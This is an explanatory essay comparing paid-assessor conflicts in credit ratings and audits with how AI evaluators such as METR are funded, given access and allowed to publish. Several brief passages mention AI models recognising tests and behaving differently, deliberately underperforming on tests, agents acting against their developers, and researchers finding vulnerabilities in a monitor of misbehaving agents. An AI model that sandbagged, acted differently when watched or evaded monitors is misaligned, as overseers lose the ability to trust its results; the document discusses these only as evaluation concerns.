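# Issuer-pays conflicts in credit ratings and audits, and what they teach about AI evaluators paid by developers

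## Who pays for credit ratings, company audits and AI evaluations

Credit rating agencies, company auditors and evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) are all assessors that give expert opinions about other organisations. A rating agency judges whether a borrower will repay a debt, an auditor judges whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, and an AI evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Outsiders rely on these opinions when they buy a bond, invest in a company or use an AI system in their business. Usually the organisation being assessed chooses the assessor, and in ratings and audits it also pays.

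This arrangement has an obvious weakness, and both of the older professions have failed publicly under it, auditors around the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 and rating agencies in the mortgage crisis of 2007–2008. It is harder to determine how much the payment arrangement contributed to either failure. That question now matters for AI too. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at a meeting with President Trump to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

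### What each opinion covers

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, usually knows more about its chances of repaying than the lenders do, and a credit rating is one way to narrow that gap. Lawrence White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* describes ratings as judgments of creditworthiness expressed as letter grades. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, the best grade is AAA, and BBB or better counts as "investment grade". The agencies prefer to call their grades opinions, partly because this lets them claim publishers' constitutional protection if investors sue. Cantor and Packer's *The credit rating industry* (1994) found that the agencies ranked borrowers correctly by default risk, but that the meaning of a letter changed over time and differed between agencies.

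A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor, an outside accountant, examines them and states whether they present the company's position fairly. This statement too is an opinion. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), a history of what the US Congress expected of auditors, describes how the profession replaced the phrase "we certify" with "in our opinion" in the early 1930s. George May, a leading partner at Price Waterhouse, told Congress at the time that accounts rest largely on conventions, assumptions and judgment. In the 1970s, a commission on auditors' responsibilities found that many users of accounts still thought the figures were the auditor's own statements.

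In an AI evaluation, the evaluator usually gives a system questions or staged scenarios and analyses its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Others examine the developer's safety procedures. The results have no standard form like a credit rating's letter grade or an auditor's paragraph. They may appear as a full report on the evaluator's website or as a few lines in the "system card", the document a developer publishes with a new model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

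### The four roles

In each field it helps to ask who is assessed, who pays, who chooses the assessor and who relies on the result. One party often fills several of these roles, and a reform may change who fills one without changing the others.

| | Credit rating | Company audit | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under assessment | The issuer, or a particular bond | The company and its accounts | The developer, or one of its models |
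| Pays | Nearly always the issuer | The company | The developer or the evaluator's own funders; the developer often supplies access and computing |
| Chooses the assessor | The issuer | The company | Usually the developer, which decides whom to admit |
| Relies on the verdict | Investors, and regulators that write ratings into their rules | Shareholders, lenders, regulators | The developer itself, its customers, governments, the public |

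The last row leaves out differences among the users of ratings. *Written Statement of Raymond W. McDaniel*, given on behalf of Moody's, one of the three large agencies, lists issuers, intermediaries, trading partners, large investors and regulators as users, each with a different purpose. Some users have to follow ratings even if they distrust them. In 1936, for example, federal regulators barred US banks from buying bonds that the "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Some users also benefit from generous ratings. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) gives the example of an insurer that must hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

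AI evaluation differs most from credit ratings and audits in how evaluators are paid. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A developer can therefore influence an evaluator without paying it.

### How issuers came to pay for ratings

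Investors paid for the first credit ratings. John Moody published them in April 1909, mostly on railroad bonds, and sold them in a printed volume. Poor's followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. No regulation yet required anyone to consult a rating, so the period is a clean test of whether ratings told investors anything. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that Moody's first ratings changed bond yields and reduced the gap between what different market participants knew.

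Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. White sets out four explanations for the change and considers none of them established.

The most common explanation is the photocopier. Once copying became cheap, an investor could copy the ratings from a friend's manual, and the agencies feared for their sales. Economists call using something without paying for it free-riding, and it is hard to prevent once a rating is published. In an earlier article, *SEC's Other Problem* (2002), White thought copying was probably the main cause. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) supports the theory behind this explanation with a formal model, in which payment by investors is efficient if something stops the free-riding, but otherwise the market produces too few ratings.

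Another explanation is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which frightened the bond market, may have made issuers willing to pay for ratings that vouched for their soundness. White doubts this, arguing that frightened investors should also have been willing to pay more for good information, and that the agencies' ratings of Penn Central's own bonds did little to recommend their services.

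The agencies may also have been slow to notice how much issuers needed them. Banks and insurers had to take ratings into account, so a borrower without a good one lost a large group of buyers. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, which represents the people who manage companies' borrowing, makes the related point that issuers pay because they expect investors to use the rating. This explains why issuers were willing to pay, but it does little to explain why the change came around 1970, because the rule for banks was by then more than thirty years old.

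White's last possible explanation is that ratings may be a business like newspapers or television, which can earn money from their audiences, from advertisers or from both. Which side ends up paying in such businesses is partly a matter of chance.

Photocopying would have weakened the agencies' old source of income and captive buyers supplied a new one, so the two explanations fit together well. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* adds two advantages that helped keep the new model in place. Everyone in the market could see a rating at the same time, and agencies got confidential information from the issuers, who were now their clients. In 2011, issuers had paid for 99 per cent of the outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A few small firms, such as Egan-Jones, continued to sell ratings to investors.

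### Why listed companies hire their own auditors

Companies were hiring their own auditors before federal law made audits compulsory. From April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked companies applying for a listing to promise independent audits, and by 1933 about 85 per cent of its listed companies had them. Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which covered new issues of securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covered continuing reports by listed companies. Several states let officials forbid the sale of securities they considered unfair, but Congress instead required companies to disclose the facts and left the judgment to investors. Independent audits gave investors some reason to believe the disclosures.

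The question of who should audit companies was open for a time. According to the SEC Historical Society, early drafts of the 1933 Act called for audits only where the accounts filed with the government looked doubtful. A later version provided for government auditors, funded by registration fees. Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of New York's society of certified public accountants, argued against this before the Senate committee.

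Carter argued that accountants who already knew a company's books could examine them faster and more cheaply than officials could, and that good accountants would not leave private practice for government work. He estimated that the average company paid 500 to 700 dollars a year for its audit. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." The committee dropped the plan for government auditors and instead required audits by independent public accountants, whom the companies would hire.

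Accounts differ on how carefully the senators weighed this. In 1958 the SEC described a committee that had considered the options at length, but Wiesen went back to the transcripts and formed a much poorer impression. The senators had to hear the 85 per cent figure twice, the chairman hurried Carter along after less than eight pages of testimony, and nobody worked out what government audits would involve or whether the fees would cover them. Wiesen also found that the committee paid little attention to the auditors' independence, although government auditors would have spared companies from paying their own examiners. If he is right, Congress left audits to firms paid by the companies because of cost and manpower, without weighing the danger of that payment.

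In return, the 1933 Act made auditors liable to investors for negligence. William O. Douglas, one of the Act's draftsmen, wrote that an accountant's duty now depended on service to investors rather than on relations with the employer. In 1934 Robert Healy, chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Senate committee that he hoped auditors would one day hold federal licences and report to shareholders instead of directors. The chairman replied that the committee already had enough to deal with.

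### Conflict of interest, independence and accuracy

An assessor has a conflict of interest when its situation gives it a reason to favour one verdict, whether or not it acts on that reason. Independence means freedom from ties that could influence the verdict. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the US Supreme Court asked auditors for total independence from the client and complete fidelity to the public, which is a demanding standard because the client pays their fee. Accuracy is separate from independence and means that the verdict matches the facts. An accurate rating agency gives its low grades to the bonds that later default, and an accurate AI evaluator finds the dangerous capability that a model has.

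An assessor can be independent and still not very good. Before 1970, credit rating agencies took no money from issuers, yet according to Bush their ratings were no better than other measures of credit quality, because everyone worked from the same public information.

White holds that for some thirty years after the switch to issuer payment, the conflict remained only a possibility because the agencies cared about their long-run reputations. But Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found an effect much sooner. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began to charge issuers in 1974, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to a reduction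 of roughly a tenth of a percentage point in the issuer's yield. It occurred only among bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that adopted issuer payment became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that investors paid. If so, S&P's grades may have risen because S&P had better information. It still looks suspicious that the grades rose mainly for the more lucrative bonds, though the issuers with the most to gain from a high grade also had the most reason to share information with the agency. Both studies can be right, since issuer payment may have both pushed ratings upward and made them more accurate, at least for ordinary corporate bonds.

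Lucas describes a case in which rating errors persisted after the fee incentive disappeared. New issues of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) fell from 509 billion dollars in 2006 to almost nothing after 2007, so S&P had no new fees to gain by rating them generously. In July 2008 analysts at the bank UBS named 257 such bonds that they expected to lose their entire principal. All 257 eventually did, but S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade at the time of the forecast. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. His paper is self-published and cites his own earlier reports for the UBS forecasts. The case also does not isolate incompetence as clearly as he suggests, because S&P still earned fees from other issuers and may simply have been slow to admit its earlier mistakes. It is still evidence against the idea that ratings become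 accurate by themselves once the fee is gone.

In AI evaluation, independence and competence can conflict. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably come into contact with AI companies during their careers.

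## How AI evaluators are hired, paid and given access in 2026

The few dozen organisations able to test advanced AI models are funded in different ways. Some charge developers a fee, others accept free use of the models but no cash, and government institutes rely on public budgets. All of them need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### Fees, free tokens and public money

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers all its outside testers compensation, either as direct payment or as credits towards the cost of running its models, and that some decline it. The company says payment never depends on an assessment's results. It mentions work by METR, SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and the security company Irregular. It does not list which testers accepted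 compensation, so the post doesn't show whether OpenAI paid for, for example, Apollo's report on its o1 model.

A fee can create a conflict of interest even if it does not depend on the result. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October 2026 that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR takes no such fees. In November 2026, it said on its website that its main income was donations, alongside a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers.

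METR's funding has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about 5 million dollars for each of its main lines of work in 2026. On 14 August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it announced commitments of around 71 million dollars over six months. CNBC compared this with the 13.6 million dollars of contributions in METR's tax filing for 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years, but 71 million dollars is a large sum for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

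On its website, METR describes the free computing power it gets from developers as "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as a form of compensation, whereas METR does not class its free tokens as funding. This difference matters less than what METR would lose if a developer withdrew the tokens. METR could probably afford to pay for the use of released models, but it cannot buy access to unreleased ones.

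Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, under a partnership the two companies announced in September 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models handle tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round from investors in August. CNBC also lists the nonprofit Transluce among the groups whose support Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking, but does not give the terms.

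The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for audits but does not carry them out, so it doesn't need developers' permission. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR would have to refuse gifts from the current employees, but Brundage sees these donors as people who know the companies from the inside and want more accountability. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes its own standards, so it would benefit if auditors checked compliance with them.

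Government institutes come closest to receiving only access from developers. They do not depend on developers for their budgets, but developers still decide whether to let them in. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, which was almost certainly METR. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic itself chose between a public institute and a private nonprofit.

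| Evaluator | Money and access | Stated by |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Fees from Anthropic | CNBC, October 2026 |
| METR | Donations and a small public contract; free tokens and early access from developers | METR, November 2026 |
| SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular | Early access to OpenAI's models, with an offer of payment | OpenAI, November 2025 |
| Vals AI | Capital from a funding round | CNBC, October 2026 |
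| AVERI | Donations, some from developers' staff; does not test models | Kahn, January 2026 |
| US CAISI | Public budget; access by voluntary agreement | Hatheway, May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Public budget; access by the developer's consent | Semafor, September 2026 |

### Depth of access and time

A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing what the evaluator sees. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of the model with and without its safeguards, because it is hard to tell from a model that refuses dangerous requests what it could do if someone bypassed the refusals. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI said that some problems may be visible only there, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test. An evaluator without access to the reasoning could run the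 same test competently and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed grading audits by four "AI Assurance Levels" in a paper that accompanied AVERI's launch. Level 1 covers some outside testing with limited access, which Kahn compares to the evaluations that developers already commission. Level 4 would provide enough assurance to support an international treaty.

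Developers can also limit how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. SecureBio disclosed that it received only four and narrowed its assessment to fit. It made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, which says an independent evaluator often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

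Even when no one softens a finding, short deadlines reduce the number of things an evaluator can look for, and readers may assume that a danger no one examined does not exist. SecureBio's disclosure is useful because it let readers see how much had been cut. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

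Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, attributes the rush to bargaining power, since companies can almost dictate the terms and evaluators can only decide which ones to accept. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator that takes no fee can still want to be invited back. Most of the evidence for this pressure comes from evaluators' accounts of their own position, such as METR's disclosure of its reasons for keeping relations cordial. This evidence shows that the incentive exists, but not how often, if ever, it has altered a report.

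### Permission to publish

Evaluators of unreleased models normally sign confidentiality agreements, whose terms determine what they can publish. OpenAI included excerpts from its contracts in the November 2025 post. Under these terms, an assessor may publish its work for research or education only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy.

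Its broad definition of confidential information covers anything the assessor produces by using an unreleased model, the assessor's other work under the contract, and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor who thought the terms unfair therefore could not publish them. In one excerpt, however, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, and non-commercial researchers may publish results from a publicly released version of the technology without approval. The developer thus has less control after release, but by then a warning comes too late to affect the decision to release.

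OpenAI lists published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that went through its review, so the approval requirement has not kept everything private. But outside readers cannot compare a published report with its first draft, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI only checked it for accuracy or also asked the evaluator to tone down a conclusion.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study by the nonprofit METR of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against them. METR wrote a private report for each company and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but, according to METR's summary, had no editorial control. Although readers could not see the missing evidence, METR told them in the public report that, except where noted, no further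 redactions had removed anything important to the conclusions.

METR used a different safeguard in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The review focused on the section about models that automate AI research. METR published its original review alongside a version updated for changes Anthropic was expected to make, included an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to rely on the original. If METR had published only the update, readers would have seen a review of an improved document without learning what the reviewers first received.

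### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from the developer's employees, who know which documents to ask for and which results look odd. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported.

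Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors" as a result. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was still committed to embedding external assessors, saw close collaboration with independent safety organisations as a core part of its safety work, and was finalising contracts with assessors whose details it would announce in the following weeks.

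The two sides may be describing the same conduct. An employee who passes internal information to an evaluator without permission could be both breaking a data rule and helping the evaluation. It is unclear from CNBC's report what the employees shared or whether they had permission. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rule any company needs. Even then, it could affect other staff as Balesni describes, because workers who cannot tell which contact is permitted have good reason to avoid evaluators altogether. A contract that names the people evaluators may talk to, and protects those conversations, would help whichever account is correct.

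Unwelcome findings about OpenAI still reached the public that month. According to METR's list of publications, the nonprofit reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the issue is hard to settle because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to the risk of its models. Another source said that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations. On 14 October METR published proposals asking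 developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company will consider sharing it where the need is great enough.

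The terms allow freer publication than OpenAI's 2025 terms. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can only require redactions of information in "narrow, predefined categories", as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the post in Spanish. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including on whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

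In return, the six work under binding agreements and separately from everyone else at METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR pays for its own part of the work. CNBC had earlier reported Anthropic as saying that METR and other nonprofits planned to pay for trials of embedded evaluation themselves, and that the company thought long-term funding should come from a pooled fund or from government.

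Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge in public. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards.

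A gradual start is sensible when an evaluator hasn't yet shown it can keep secrets, but it also means that Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio after reading what SecureBio has written about Anthropic. In its own post, Anthropic lists four things an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Evaluators on the lowest level don't have freedom to publish, and Accenture struggles to meet the requirement of financial independence because Anthropic funds its work.

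Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator that has power over the bank, while METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes two security specialists. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and predicted that the team would spend most of its time trying to keep up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the news and hoped that other developers would follow.

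David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. According to Clubic, they object to the two organisations' common ties to the AI safety movement, not to fees. METR grew out of that movement and Anthropic has close links to it, and shared beliefs could make an evaluator sympathetic. The objection is hard to test from outside, though the reviews METR has published since the announcement give some idea of how it uses its position.

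### What Anthropic removed in November

One of these reviews still followed older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. The authors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the deeper access of the new arrangement, and called their review "relatively lightweight". The unused veto may still have influenced their writing, since they knew about it from the start, but the disclosure at least lets readers take it into account.

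On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

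In this case, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow, fixed categories in the October announcement. The simplest explanation may be timing. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said her colleagues had been working on the investigation "for the last few months", so at least part of it predates the embedded arrangement. If future reviews carry the same clause, however, the narrow categories will have had little practical effect.

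METR did use its freedom to disagree. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer would be unlikely to publish this about itself, so the judgment counts against the suspicion that METR writes whatever Anthropic would like.

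The redactions also left outside researchers without most of the reasoning behind the conclusion they would most want to check, about whether AI progress will keep accelerating. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, might slow research down. METR reported that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz noted with regret that Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind this.

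Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, had argued that AI evaluation cannot yet work like an ordinary audit. Auditors check claims against settled standards, but developers do not make standardised claims about safety, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She thinks standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments without seeing the grounds for them.

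Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, and a faster race is one of the dangers that evaluators warn about. The same details would also be valuable trade secrets, and readers of the published assessment cannot tell which consideration weighed more. METR has seen the evidence, but it may comment on the redactions only in ways that do not reveal what Anthropic removed.

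## How payment by the assessed company can change a verdict

An assessor paid by the company it assesses may find a problem and knowingly let it pass to keep the client. It may also try to be fair and still reach a more favorable judgment than an assessor without that tie would have. The published opinion looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. The threat of a fine can deter an auditor who is considering lying, but it has much less effect on one who sincerely believes the accounts are sound.

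### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has overstated its profits. If the auditor insists on a correction, the client may take its business elsewhere. If the auditor lets the figures stand, it will probably keep the client, but an investor or a regulator may later discover what happened. For an auditor who cares only about money, leniency pays when

*(fall in the chance of losing the client) × (value of the client's future fees) > (chance of exposure) × (loss on exposure)*

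Suppose leniency cuts an auditor's chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points, and the client's future fees are worth $10 million. Leniency is then worth 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, the expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million. The expected gain from leniency is larger than the expected loss, even though exposure would cost the auditor five times what the client is worth.

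A small rise in the chance of exposure reverses the result. At 6 per cent the gain and the expected loss are equal, and at 10 per cent the expected loss is $5 million. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect as doubling the chance of exposure, but an auditor cannot pay more than it owns, which limits what penalties can do when exposure is rare.

The number of clients matters because much of the loss would be business from other companies. Say the auditor has ten other clients, each also worth $10 million, and exposure would drive away half of them, costing it the $50 million. A firm with only four other clients would lose $20 million, so its expected loss is just $1 million. A firm with twenty others would lose $100 million, so its expected loss is $5 million and honesty is more profitable. This is roughly why the accounting researchers DeAngelo and Simunic argued in the 1980s that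 large audit firms should resist pressure better than small ones. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews their argument.

The argument is weaker if the firm is lenient to everyone and its failures come to light together. If all 21 clients of the larger firm want a favour, leniency to all of them is worth $63 million. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a slump that exposes every case at once. Even if the firm then lost every client, its expected loss would be only $10.5 million, because it can lose its reputation only once.

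| Illustrative case | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss | Leniency pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 other clients, 5% chance of exposure | $3m | $2.5m | Yes |
| 10 other clients, 10% chance of exposure | $3m | $5m | No |
| 4 other clients, 5% chance of exposure | $3m | $1m | Yes |
| 20 other clients, 5% chance of exposure | $3m | $5m | No |
| Lenient to all 21 clients, 5% chance that a slump exposes everything | $63m | $10.5m | Yes |

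Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a real audit, but there is evidence about some of them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite studies from 1988 and 1992 which found that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so auditors do risk losing the client. Some auditors also offer a cheap first audit in the hope of profitable work later, known as low-balling, so keeping the client is worth more to them than the current fee suggests. The evidence on whether low-balling makes auditors more compliant is mixed. In 1995 the US Congress reduced the other side of the inequality, the auditor's loss on exposure. Until then, investors who won a securities fraud case could recover their whole loss from an auditor that was only partly to blame. The new law limited the auditor's liability to its own share.

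The future fees can stand for anything valuable that the client could withhold. For METR, this would be early access to unreleased models.

### When reputation is enough

An assessor caught giving a biased verdict loses mainly its reputation. Rating agencies have long argued that this risk keeps them honest, because investors would ignore an agency they no longer believed and issuers would then stop paying it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) uses a mathematical model to examine when this argument holds.

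In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults and a bad one sometimes does. The agency announces its fee, studies the investment, gets an imperfect indication of its quality and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating, which would only lower the price, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

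The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the future business it expects to lose. That expected loss is the value of its future business multiplied by the chance of exposure. The chance of exposure is the chance that its analysis was right about the bad investment multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. This is the same inequality as before, except that an honest bad rating now loses the fee for certain. If, for example, the analysis is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 18 per cent, and the agency stays honest only if its future business is worth more than about 5.6 times the fee. If a boom cuts defaults among bad investments to 5 per cent, the future business must be worth more than 22 times the fee.

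A boom also raises the fee an agency can charge for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. A trusting investor might be a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out. Issuers will pay more for a good rating when more investors trust it, and Bolton and colleagues assume that there are more trusting investors in good times. So agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings when defaults are rare and few people are checking them.

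Reputation also restrains an agency less when it has little future business to protect. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates ratings in the second period because no business follows. It rates honestly in the first only if it values future profits enough. This condition is easier to meet early in a boom in new issues, when years of fees lie ahead, than near the end.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a single agency whose reputation depends on its own record. The agency may rate accurately for a time to build trust, then exploit that trust by collecting fees for inflated ratings, so a good record is weaker evidence of future honesty than it appears. In the model, the incentive to tell the truth also weakens as more of the agency's business comes from rating complex products. A new type of product makes this worse because the agency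 has no record in it to lose, and if the new market is big enough, the fees may outweigh any damage to its reputation elsewhere.

Actual ratings partly fit this pattern. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, agencies later downgraded structured finance securities more than ten times as often as they upgraded them, but upgraded municipal and sovereign bonds slightly more often than they downgraded them. Issuers pay for nearly all ratings, so payment alone does not explain the difference. Nor does the difference prove that agencies were deliberately lenient on structured finance, since Money and Banking also blames optimistic assumptions in their models.

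Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, reject the common story that issuer payment compromised ratings. In their model, reputation ensures sound ratings. Theory alone is unlikely to settle whether reputation is enough, because that depends on how soon investors discover a bad rating and how many of them act on it. Bolton and colleagues assumed that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admitted was "somewhat extreme". In reality an agency can nearly always say that its analysts got it wrong, so exposure is less likely than in their model and reputation is a weaker restraint.

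### Bias without intent

The models assume that the assessor knows the truth and chooses whether to report it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think this is wrong for most professionals. They believe deliberate corruption is the exception, and that far more auditors slant their conclusions under pressures that build gradually and that they hardly notice. They call this process moral seduction.

Payment can begin to influence a verdict through the way people read evidence. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to unknowingly look for support for it and examine contrary facts more harshly. Accounting leaves plenty of room for this, for instance when an auditor must judge the value of an untraded asset. In an earlier paper, Moore and George Loewenstein argued that self-interest works automatically, whereas acting on professional duty takes deliberate thought, so time pressure favours self-interest.

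The auditor's task of accepting or rejecting the company's own figures may add to the problem. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves.

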